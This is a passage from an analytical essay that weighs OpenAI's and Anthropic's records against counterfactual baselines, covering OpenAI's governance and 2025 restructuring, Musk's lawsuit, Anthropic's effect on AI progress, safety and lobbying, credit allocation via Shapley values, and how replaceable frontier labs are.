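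OpenAI's Charter contained no criteria for when the board should dismiss anyone. But a primary duty to humanity implies that directors who no longer trust the chief executive should act even if investors lose money, and in that sense Altman's dismissal was consistent with the Charter. It is less clear that the decision was about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, but not the full review. According to the summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

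Altman's return is harder to reconcile with the Charter. His dismissal put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Money was not the employees' only motive for backing him, since many also thought the board had behaved badly by barely explaining itself. The directors had the legal power to keep Altman out, but found that using it might leave them in charge of a company without employees. OpenAI had created this constraint itself by moving its staff into the for-profit in 2019 and relying on Microsoft for computing power.

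### The recapitalisation of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for health care, education and science. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. By May 2025 the plan had changed, and OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that the nonprofit would control the new company and own a large share of it. In October the two states agreed not to object, on 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with the two earlier arrangements:

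| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None | Approves safety decisions and appoints directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
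| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26% (about $130 billion), plus a right to more shares |

The nonprofit has substantial formal power over safety. A committee of its board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the company's directors may consider only the mission in such decisions. But all except one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the directors would largely be checking their own decisions. The nonprofit's right to more shares takes effect only if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, gives it a financial reason to prefer speed.

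An ordinary start-up would have had no charity to restructure, and OpenAI's first proposal would have left it looking much like an ordinary public benefit corporation. The state attorneys general required most of the improvements to that proposal, so OpenAI's managers deserve little credit for them. Its founders deserve some, since the attorneys general had this power only because the founders chose to set up a charity in 2015.

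The states also required the new company to adopt the Charter as its operating principles, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. The critics doubted that this promise was legally binding, because OpenAI had not put it in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI entirely abandoned a separate promise to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

Six months later, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*, none of which was to stand aside for a safer project. He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not say what would trigger them or promise to stop competing. He promised to be open about changes to the principles but did not explain how the five principles related to the Charter. In June, OpenAI (2026)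 described them as the guide to its work. Because a lab can rewrite its own standards, the fair approach is to judge each decision by the text in force when the lab made it, and to judge dropping a promise as a separate decision.

### What the court compared

Musk sued in August 2024 over about $38 million he had given the nonprofit. Ruwitch (2026) reported that he wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit dismantled, and that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

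Under the law of charitable trusts, the court had to compare OpenAI's conduct with the purpose attached to Musk's donations. It did not have to decide whether the world was better off with OpenAI or whether an ordinary start-up would have behaved worse. Musk claimed that he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he had made a gift for its general purposes, which creates no trust. Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on both sides to send the question to trial.

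This test resembles the self-set standard, but it concerns promises to a donor rather than those in the Charter. The two sets of promises can conflict. A nonprofit that published every model it built, including dangerous ones, would have met both of Musk's terms but failed the duty to humanity that OpenAI accepted in 2018.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk argued that OpenAI's breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the result substantive because, in his view,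 it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that nobody had made a finding on the breach itself. Molo is right, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its purpose.

The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. Musk had asked the day before for an immediate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal. By 10 August she had not ruled on the request and he had not appealed. She has expressed doubt about his remaining claims, which concern competition law, because competition in AI is so fierce. She appointed a mediator in July.

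### Whether the mission needs this much capital

OpenAI's main defence is that its mission is impossible without very large sums. In September 2025 it argued that the recapitalisation would let it raise the capital it needed, and that the nonprofit would grow richer along with the company. Altman has defended buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue was still relatively small, because he says AI must become cheap and plentiful for everyone to benefit. The 2017 figures support part of this defence. A lab living on donations could not have trained today's frontier models, and a lab far behind the frontier would have had less influence over how others build them.

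The critics answer that the commercial company was supposed to serve the mission but has become the goal. Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring plainly did not advance the charitable mission, although the final version was much better than the first. The critics have the stronger argument, because OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve safe and beneficial AGI. The mission therefore does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself, and the need for this much capital comes from its separate commitment to technical leadership.

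The need for capital also explains some decisions better than others. Investors may well have insisted on removing the profit caps, and few would put billions into a company legally bound to stop competing. But this means the financing conflicts with the promise to stand aside, and each new investor makes that promise harder to keep. The need for capital explains much less about the computing pledge, which OpenAI made after Microsoft had committed its $10 billion.

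### How the record compares

Under the absence baseline, the verdict leans against OpenAI, with low confidence. OpenAI probably did more than DeepMind to bring forward the public race, and it trained many of the people who founded its competitors. Someone who thinks Google would have used an unchallenged lead badly could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

OpenAI's record is somewhat better than a venture-funded start-up's would have been in its place, even without counting the training it paused and the model it withheld in 2026. A start-up would not have given a charity the power to dismiss its chief executive or halt a release, or given an attorney general a way to impose 20 conditions. Most of this advantage comes from choices made between 2015 and 2019, and OpenAI's managers have since tried to give up much of it.

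OpenAI falls short of its own promises. This judgment is firmer than the comparison with a rival start-up because it does not depend on guessing what anyone else would have done. The clearest case is the computing pledge, followed by the conflicts of interest. The promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it remains untested, since OpenAI has never declared that such a rival was close enough to trigger it.

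OpenAI falls still further short of the ideal baseline, even allowing for its need for Microsoft's money. It could have kept safety researchers employed by the nonprofit, published how much computing power they received, and given the nonprofit a majority of directors with no seat on the company's board.

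## The world with and without Anthropic

The fullest public debate about an absence baseline concerns Anthropic. In 2025 and 2026, employees, an early investor and several critics described how AI might have developed if Dario Amodei and his colleagues had not left OpenAI to found the company in 2021.

Anthropic may have sped up AI, added to safety research and to good norms among the labs, changed laws through lobbying, and drawn new competitors into the field. The effect of founding Anthropic also depends on what its staff would have done elsewhere, which is part of the baseline.

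### How much Anthropic sped up AI

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" in a 2025 essay that starts with their work years before the company existed. Amodei and Tom Brown, later a co-founder, worked on the 2017 method for training AI systems on human judgments. In January 2020, they and two other future founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. The same circle led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. By Ellen's count, OpenAI went from the first GPT model to GPT-3 in three years, using a thousand times as many parameters and ten thousand times as much computing power.

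Ellen argued that no other company was ready to do this. Even after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, could not persuade the company's executives to invest much more in language models. They did so only after ChatGPT. Without GPT-2, Microsoft might not have made its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Ellen guessed that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He concluded that scaling GPT and founding a competitor each sped up AI so much that nothing the founders did later could make up for it.

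"A few years" may be too long, since Google had built LaMDA and PaLM by 2022. The larger problem is that GPT-3 came out before Anthropic existed, so it would have been built even if Anthropic had never been founded. The founders' work at OpenAI is therefore relevant to judging them, but not to judging the company. And the better they were at scaling models, the more they would have sped up OpenAI by staying there.

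Anthropic's own contribution to the acceleration is smaller and harder to see. It released no public chatbot before ChatGPT, although OpenAI reportedly rushed ChatGPT out partly because of rumours that Anthropic was preparing one. From 2023 Anthropic competed openly, and in April of that year a leaked investor pitch described plans for a much larger model. This surprised some supporters. According to a forum writer who had talked to Anthropic employees, the early investor Dustin Moskovitz believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees replied that this had been a priority for a time but never a commitment. Anyone who backed the founding on Moskovitz's understanding expected almost no acceleration, but Anthropic did cause some, probably a matter of months.

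### What a company at the frontier can do for safety

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. He said publicly, in explaining the move, that he felt worse about the AI landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic than with it. He argued that a frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can study alignment (making AI do what people intend) on the most capable models and publish the results, show the public alarming behaviour in those models, and support regulation with the authority of an industry leader. He thought these benefits outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race.

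He was less sure than he wanted to be that Anthropic is good on balance, and he doubted that it would do the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He also put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. In his view, the ordinary benefits of advanced AI do not justify that risk, so the only workable defence of building superintelligence is that someone else would build it anyway. His case for Anthropic therefore depends entirely on a comparison with what would happen without it.

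Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that such a company could reduce risk in three ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can gain a recruiting advantage from being responsible, which puts pressure on other companies to match it. And it can tell the world how its models behave, whatever its competitors do. He compared the first to a campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, to get food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies, and he thought about half of the pledges, perhaps more, had held.

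Karnofsky also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress by itself but thought the overall result would be worse. He rejects Hassabis's description of the race as a prisoners' dilemma, because too many of the players do not want to slow down even if everyone else does. He said those players would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew.

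This is better evidence about closing Anthropic in 2025 than about founding it in 2021. Far fewer companies wanted to race in 2021, and if Ellen is right about Google's executives, Google, one of the richest companies, was still hesitating. Karnofsky is also far from neutral. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that he is married to an Anthropic co-founder and has a large financial stake in the company's success. Carlsmith also accepted shares, at least for the time being, and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

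In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) called the strategy deeply flawed but conceded that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. The concession carries more weight because it comes from a critic. Ellen gave the safety work almost no credit. He saw no groundbreaking progress in it, and thought customers and regulators would have forced any company to control its chatbot's behaviour, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot alarmed the public. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 called Ellen's essay one-sided and disputed many of its factual claims, including its dismissal of the research.

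How much alignment research matters depends partly on how a person expects humanity to survive advanced AI. One forum writer compared two invented worlds. In the first, companies spend $200 billion on making AI more capable and $0.1 billion on alignment; in the second, they spend $210 billion and $1 billion. He argued that it would be odd if only the first world survived, since companies in the second spend just 5% more on capabilities but ten times as much on alignment. His opponent replied that alignment may be so much harder than building dangerous AI that neither sum would solve it in time. On that view, the hope is that governments will stop the work, and spending 5% more on capabilities only gives them less time to do so. Extra money also helps less when each insight depends on the one before it.

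### Lobbying

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Anthropic opposed creating a new state agency and enforcing the law before any harm occurred, preferring to hold companies liable afterwards. It gave the bill lukewarm support after legislators amended it, but the governor vetoed it. Ellen counts this heavily against the company.

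It counts for less under the absence baseline. OpenAI opposed the bill, and without Anthropic the legislators might have kept a stronger text that no leading developer supported. A veto seems at least as likely in that case. The following year Amodei wrote publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Ellen called this a major contribution, though Amodei also wanted state laws to stay narrowly focused on transparency. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz judged that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's lobbying has probably had a small net effect so far, and it isn't clear whether that effect has been good or bad.

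### Who else would have paid, and whom they would have paid

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major AI safety donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Critics often ask him why he funds a technology he fears. He answered that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative worlds ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He thought the founders had turned to investors like him to keep the profit motive from shaping their early strategy. He was unsure, but thought that having investors known for their concern about safety may also have helped with recruiting. He spends the proceeds of such investments on AI safety. It was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined to invest.

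Later start-ups by former OpenAI staff have raised billions from ordinary investors, which supports Tallinn's argument, but they did so after ChatGPT, when the commercial case was clear. In 2021, Anthropic could probably have been funded by venture capital, though this was not certain, and it might then have had a weaker governance structure. Tallinn's money may have affected what sort of company Anthropic became more than whether it existed.

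Tallinn conceded that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory. In ordinary reasoning about consequences, a person considers what would change if they alone acted differently. Functional decision theory instead requires choosing as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If every investor worried about AI thinks "someone else will fund the lab", they all invest, and under the theory each should be judged by the result of that shared policy. Tallinn noted that his policy had matched those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

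Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, rejected this defence of his decision. He argued that people's choices depend on so many personal differences that hardly anyone else's decision is really the same as one's own, and the theory then gives the ordinary answer. He had declined because he did not want to signal approval, take part in something he thought dangerous, or acquire a reason to think well of the company. Karnofsky similarly argued that his withdrawal from the race would be very little evidence of what other companies will do.

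The same dispute arose over a larger investor. *What is Anthropic?* (Confino, 2023) reported that Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which had already received $300 million from Google. In the forum thread *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*, one commenter argued that without Anthropic the money would have gone to a company indifferent to alignment. On this view, Anthropic was in effect taxing the general enthusiasm for AI, at a rate of very roughly 50%, and spending the revenue on safety. The arrangement would look worse if the money had come from donors, who could have funded other good causes.

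Another commenter replied that Amazon would probably have had nothing to buy. They argued that no other company would have come close to competing with OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders were the people who had made GPT scaling work. Others in the thread pointed to Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman co-founded in 2022, and to Musk's xAI. One suspected that those companies took off only because Anthropic had intensified the race, while another thought ChatGPT would have been enough.

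Later events favour parts of both answers. Inflection raised more than a billion dollars but lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, so money alone did not make a lasting rival. Musk had his own quarrel with OpenAI, so he would probably have started xAI anyway. Amazon eventually invested $50 billion in OpenAI, two months before its 2026 agreement to invest more in Anthropic, according to daily.dev's news summary *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Such an investment was hardly possible in 2023, when OpenAI depended on Microsoft. Without Anthropic, Amazon might have spent a few years on its own models or on a weaker start-up and then helped OpenAI grow even larger.

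The assumed tax rate looks much too high. daily.dev reports that in the 2026 deal, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, and most of that computing power will presumably train and run commercial models. Even a much lower rate would be an improvement if the alternative company paid almost nothing.

### Where the staff would have gone

Carlsmith proposed imagining the world without Anthropic, but warned that this also requires imagining what all its current staff would be doing. It is easy to leave that out, and so to count their safety research as lost without considering what they would have done instead. He took seriously the complaint that Anthropic employs too many of the people who worry about AI, who might do more good if they were spread across governments, non-profits and other companies.

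The figures below are invented, on a scale where positive numbers are good for the world. They compare the same staff in three places.

| Where the staff work | Speeding up AI | Safety research and norms | Lobbying | New entrants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −9 | +12 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| OpenAI and Google | −8 | +5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Universities, non-profits and government | −2 | +7 | 0 | 0 | +5 |

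Suppose that without Anthropic, three quarters of the staff would be at OpenAI and Google and the rest outside the industry. The baseline is then 0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × 5 = −1, and Anthropic scores 0 − (−1) = +1. If the split is half and half, the baseline is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 5 = +1, and Anthropic scores −1. Moving a quarter of the staff changes the sign of the result, although Anthropic's own row stays the same. The worlds with and without Anthropic score equally if five eighths of the staff would have gone to the other labs.

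The share of Anthropic's staff who would otherwise have worked at other labs is unknown. The founders came from OpenAI, as did many colleagues who followed them. In June 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described a one-sided contest for talent, and the engineers who moved would presumably have stayed where they were. Carlsmith, by contrast, came from a grant-maker, and had he not joined Anthropic he might well have gone on writing about AI risk from outside the companies. The share who would have worked at other labs is probably well above five eighths among engineers, and it may be lower among policy and safety staff.

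What the safety-minded staff would have achieved had they stayed at OpenAI also matters. Many who left had worked there because they cared about safety, some of them in ordinary engineering jobs. If more of them had stayed, they might have given OpenAI's board better support in November 2023 or helped the superalignment team get the computing power it was promised. But those who did stay and tried to do such things mostly failed. A commenter on Ellen's essay argued more generally that if people who fear AI avoid frontier work, the first effect is that those left doing it care less about the danger, and any slowing is smaller and secondary.

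### OpenAI and Google alone at the frontier

By 2026 some defenders were describing the world without Anthropic more specifically. One forum writer argued that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be the only companies at the frontier, possibly with OpenAI pulling ahead as AI begins to improve AI. He doubted that this world would have as much cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. It might also have less research on models deliberately trained to misbehave so that scientists can study them, and it would lack the hundreds of billions of dollars that he expected Anthropic's success to bring to AI safety. He argued that critics must show both that Anthropic sped up AI and that those two companies alone would have done better. He remained unsure which world was better overall.

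The expected donations should count for less than their face value because they depend on the value of Anthropic's shares and on employees keeping their promises to donate, and they may arrive too late to help. One employee said in late 2025 that early staff could have the company match their donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. He added that some large gifts had been arranged in confidence, but that outsiders could not yet see much of the result.

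A related exchange was about whether fewer labs would be safer. One writer said humanity would not be better off if OpenAI took over Anthropic, because he trusted Anthropic's leaders more and the other competitors would keep racing. He had disapproved of Anthropic's founding but had come to think it was a good choice. He thought the opposite about OpenAI's. A critic answered that the race would be easier to end if one fewer large company had to leave it. With two equal labs instead of three, each has a one in two chance of winning instead of one in three, so each has 50% more to gain from making the technology safe. The reply was that one large company may be harder to stop than two companies half its size.

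If we count only from 2021, the absence baseline slightly favours Anthropic, but confidence is low. OpenAI already had GPT-3 and Microsoft's backing by then, most of Anthropic's engineers would probably have worked for OpenAI or Google, and even a hostile critic grants that rivals copied some of Anthropic's practices. The main doubt concerns 2021 to 2023, when a field with fewer well-funded competitors might have stayed quieter for longer. If we count the founders' whole careers, the verdict leans against them, because their work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 helped start the contest they now use as their excuse. That verdict also depends on a guess about how soon others would have scaled language models.

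### Several sufficient causes

All these verdicts come from subtraction, which fails when an outcome has several causes and each would have been enough, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. If two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, and either stone would have broken it, removing one thrower changes nothing, so subtraction implies that neither is responsible. Tallinn's defence has the same form, in that either his money or the available venture capital would have been enough to start Anthropic.

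The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides an outcome among everyone who contributed to it. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of joining. For a party *i* among *n* parties, it is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group of parties without *i*, |S| is the number of parties in it, and v(S) is the value the group produces by itself. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. The second is the value *i* adds by joining them.

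In a model with three parties (the founders, Tallinn and venture capital), Anthropic comes into existence once the founders have money from at least one of the other two.

| Order of joining | Whose arrival completes the company |
|---|---|
| Founders, Tallinn, venture capital | Tallinn |
| Founders, venture capital, Tallinn | Venture capital |
| Tallinn, founders, venture capital | Founders |
| Venture capital, founders, Tallinn | Founders |
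| Tallinn, venture capital, founders | Founders |
| Venture capital, Tallinn, founders | Founders |

The founders, Tallinn and venture capital can join the company in six possible orders. Tallinn's arrival completes it in one of them, so he receives a sixth of the credit or blame for its existence. Venture capital also receives a sixth, and the founders receive two thirds. Comparing the world with and without Tallinn gives him none, because the founders and venture capital are enough to form the company.

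The difference is larger for the labs as a group. Suppose dangerous AI arrives twelve months sooner if any two of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete, and a third competitor adds nothing. Removing any one lab then changes nothing, so by subtraction none of them is to blame, even though together they brought dangerous AI forward by a year. The Shapley value assigns four months to each lab, much as each of Glover's bandits is responsible for a hundred beans.

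Subtraction can also give too much credit. Suppose Anthropic invents a safeguard worth 10 points that helps only if OpenAI adopts it too. The benefit would disappear if either company were absent, so subtraction credits each with all 10 points, for a total of 20. The Shapley value splits the benefit and gives each company 5. This matters for Karnofsky's hope of exporting safety measures that are easy to adopt, since the companies that adopt a measure contribute to its benefit.

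The Shapley value has weaknesses too. The shares depend on how one lists the parties. If we count venture capital as two separate funds, Tallinn's share falls from a sixth to a twelfth, although he has done nothing different. The method also requires a value for every possible group, including a world with Anthropic and no OpenAI, which is hard to imagine because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. And while it suits dividing responsibility among investors afterwards, subtraction is better for deciding whether to invest. If Anthropic would have existed without Tallinn's money, his sixth of the blame does not mean that declining would have prevented a sixth of the harm.

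## How a growing number of labs changes who would take a lab's place

Any estimate of a lab's effect depends on which other companies could have done the same work. In 2014, only a handful of corporate research groups could have done it. By late 2026, at least nine companies had released models within about seven months of the best.

### Candidates at four dates

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, hardly anyone else was openly trying to build AGI. Google Brain, Facebook's new AI laboratory, Microsoft and Baidu had the money and researchers to take up DeepMind's work, but they mostly wanted to improve products such as speech recognition and image search. Without DeepMind, a programme aimed at AGI might not have started until OpenAI, whose founders were themselves reacting to DeepMind.

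By 2021, the companies that could have taken Anthropic's place included OpenAI and Google, which already had large language models, and start-ups such as Cohere and AI21 Labs, which were training their own. OpenAI was the most likely replacement because it would have kept many of Anthropic's early staff if Anthropic had not been founded.

ChatGPT drew many more companies into the field. The list of 2023 models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a government institute in Abu Dhabi, and Musk founded xAI that year. But the newcomers' models were still weak. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The newcomers' best 2023 model, Mistral's Mixtral, scored 118. Late that year a contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China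 and technology, said that no open model came close to GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. The first model from outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pass GPT-4's score was Meta's Llama 3.1, released 16 months after GPT-4. If OpenAI had closed in 2023, Anthropic or Google would have taken its place, despite the many new start-ups.

By late 2026 the newcomers were much closer. The table gives each company's highest score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The last column gives the time between the listed model's release and the first release, by anyone, of a higher-scoring model.

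| Company | Model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |
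| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 7 |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 16 |

Most of these scores could be off by two or three points, so the order from Moonshot to Meta means little. Google's position was also temporary. In October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which the public could not use yet but which came top of a different index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #192*.

### How long a lead lasts

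GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures are for models, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own older ones. If we count companies instead, the top place changed hands nine times between GPT-4's release and September 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI held it for three stretches of roughly six to seven months each. Some of the changes reflect differences too small to trust. GPT-5.5 Pro was just ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Epoch AI's June data and just behind it in the September data. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level by 19 November.

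The most useful figure for judging a lab is how long another company took to match its best model. Anthropic took 352 days to match OpenAI's GPT-4, Google took 103 days to match GPT-5, and Anthropic took 47 days to match GPT-5.5 Pro. If OpenAI had shut down just before each release and its rivals had kept to their schedules, an equally capable model would have arrived that much later.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give another measure. Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier record-holders to find the latest date when the record-holder was not clearly better. On average, the open models were four months behind, or six months if the open model had to score higher than the record-holder. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

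The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The leading labs also do not always release their best models. One forum analysis found that public tests understate the gap by almost half, though some of the difference may come from outside services that run the open models badly.

Government testers got similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On tasks that involve breaking into computer systems, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model six to seven months behind on a similar measure.

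### A toy model of first arrival

A simple model shows why the number of labs matters. Suppose n labs are working independently towards a milestone, such as an AI that can do a researcher's job, and each would take T years on average to reach it. Each lab's waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of success in the coming year is the same however long it has been trying.

Each lab then succeeds at a rate of 1/T per year. The rates add up, so the first success among n labs comes at a rate of n/T, after an average wait of T/n years. With one lab fewer, the average wait is T/(n − 1). The delay from removing a lab is therefore

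T/(n − 1) − T/n = T / (n(n − 1))

With T set at 12, an invented figure, the results in years are:

| Number of labs | Wait with all of them | Wait without one | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 0.13 |

The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of labs. By the same formula, founding a second lab brings the milestone forward by six years, and founding a sixth brings it forward by about five months.

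Real labs don't fit the model's assumptions. They copy one another, so removing one might slow the others. A lab may also have caused others to enter, and without it they would be absent too. Labs also differ in strength. The next table starts with six equal labs and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Wait with the lab | Wait without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal, independent labs | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
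| Without its ideas, each of the others would need 15 years alone | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Its founding drew in two of the others | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| It is one of three leaders, and three weaker labs would each need 48 years alone | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

All three changes increase the delay, so the simple formula probably makes labs look too easy to replace. But the delay is shorter if every lab has to wait for the same generation of chips, because several will then be ready at about the same time, and losing one will cause a delay only as long as its short lead over the next.

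### Whether the newcomers only follow

One forum writer argued that nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pursues AGI nearly as effectively, and that most other companies are either following those three or taking the wrong approach. The writer's main example was OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, previewed in September 2024. Many researchers had been experimenting with the idea, but they put large resources into it only after OpenAI demonstrated it. The writer thought that if the three leading labs stopped, AGI might come five to ten years later. Another participant went further, saying that breakthroughs often depend on a few people whose approach was unpopular at the time, such as Alec Radford, who developed the first GPT at OpenAI.

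Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Many of the companies following them are Chinese and have far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

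Followers can make up part of the difference by training on the answers of a leader's model. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guessed that the method makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but does not close it. Followers may also depend on one another. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* repeats a second-hand account that other Chinese labs keep up by further training DeepSeek's open model.

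The counterargument is that labs that now follow others can learn to lead. DeepSeek developed its own training methods, which large labs can copy as easily as small labs copy theirs. It also released a capable reasoning model four months after o1's preview, although *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it had not fully caught up. The gap matters less to many customers than to researchers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Meta and xAI have plenty of computing power, and any newcomer could hire researchers from a lab that closed.

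It is unknown how much Kimi K3 owes to American models. When Moonshot released it in July, Axios declared that it had erased America's lead, but Transformer noted in *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* that Moonshot itself said the model was not at the frontier.

The argument about followers is strong if all three leading labs stop. In the last row of the table, the wait would then rise from 3.2 years to 16, whereas with six equal labs it would rise only from two years to four. The argument is much weaker if only one lab stops, because the followers would still have two leaders to copy and probably stay a few months behind them. A critic who wants Anthropic to close therefore cannot count the five to ten years of delay that closing all three might bring. Nor can a defender cite a dozen companies as independent replacements, since several of them might stall without a leader.

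### Restraint and imitation

By the same reasoning, a single lab that holds back for safety delays progress less now that the field has grown. In the model with six equal labs, one that stops for good delays the milestone by 0.4 years, and one that merely pauses delays it by less. Each additional lab that stops has a larger effect. A second adds 0.6 years and a third adds a full year, so three labs that stop together delay the milestone by two years.

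A safety practice that others copy can protect more labs in a larger field. Suppose a new test halves the chance of a serious accident at every lab that uses it. Besides itself, its inventor could protect at most one rival in a field of two labs but might protect five in a field of six, and it would not need to be far ahead to do so. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and by early December OpenAI had announced that it would allow "at least some form" of the same arrangement, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*.

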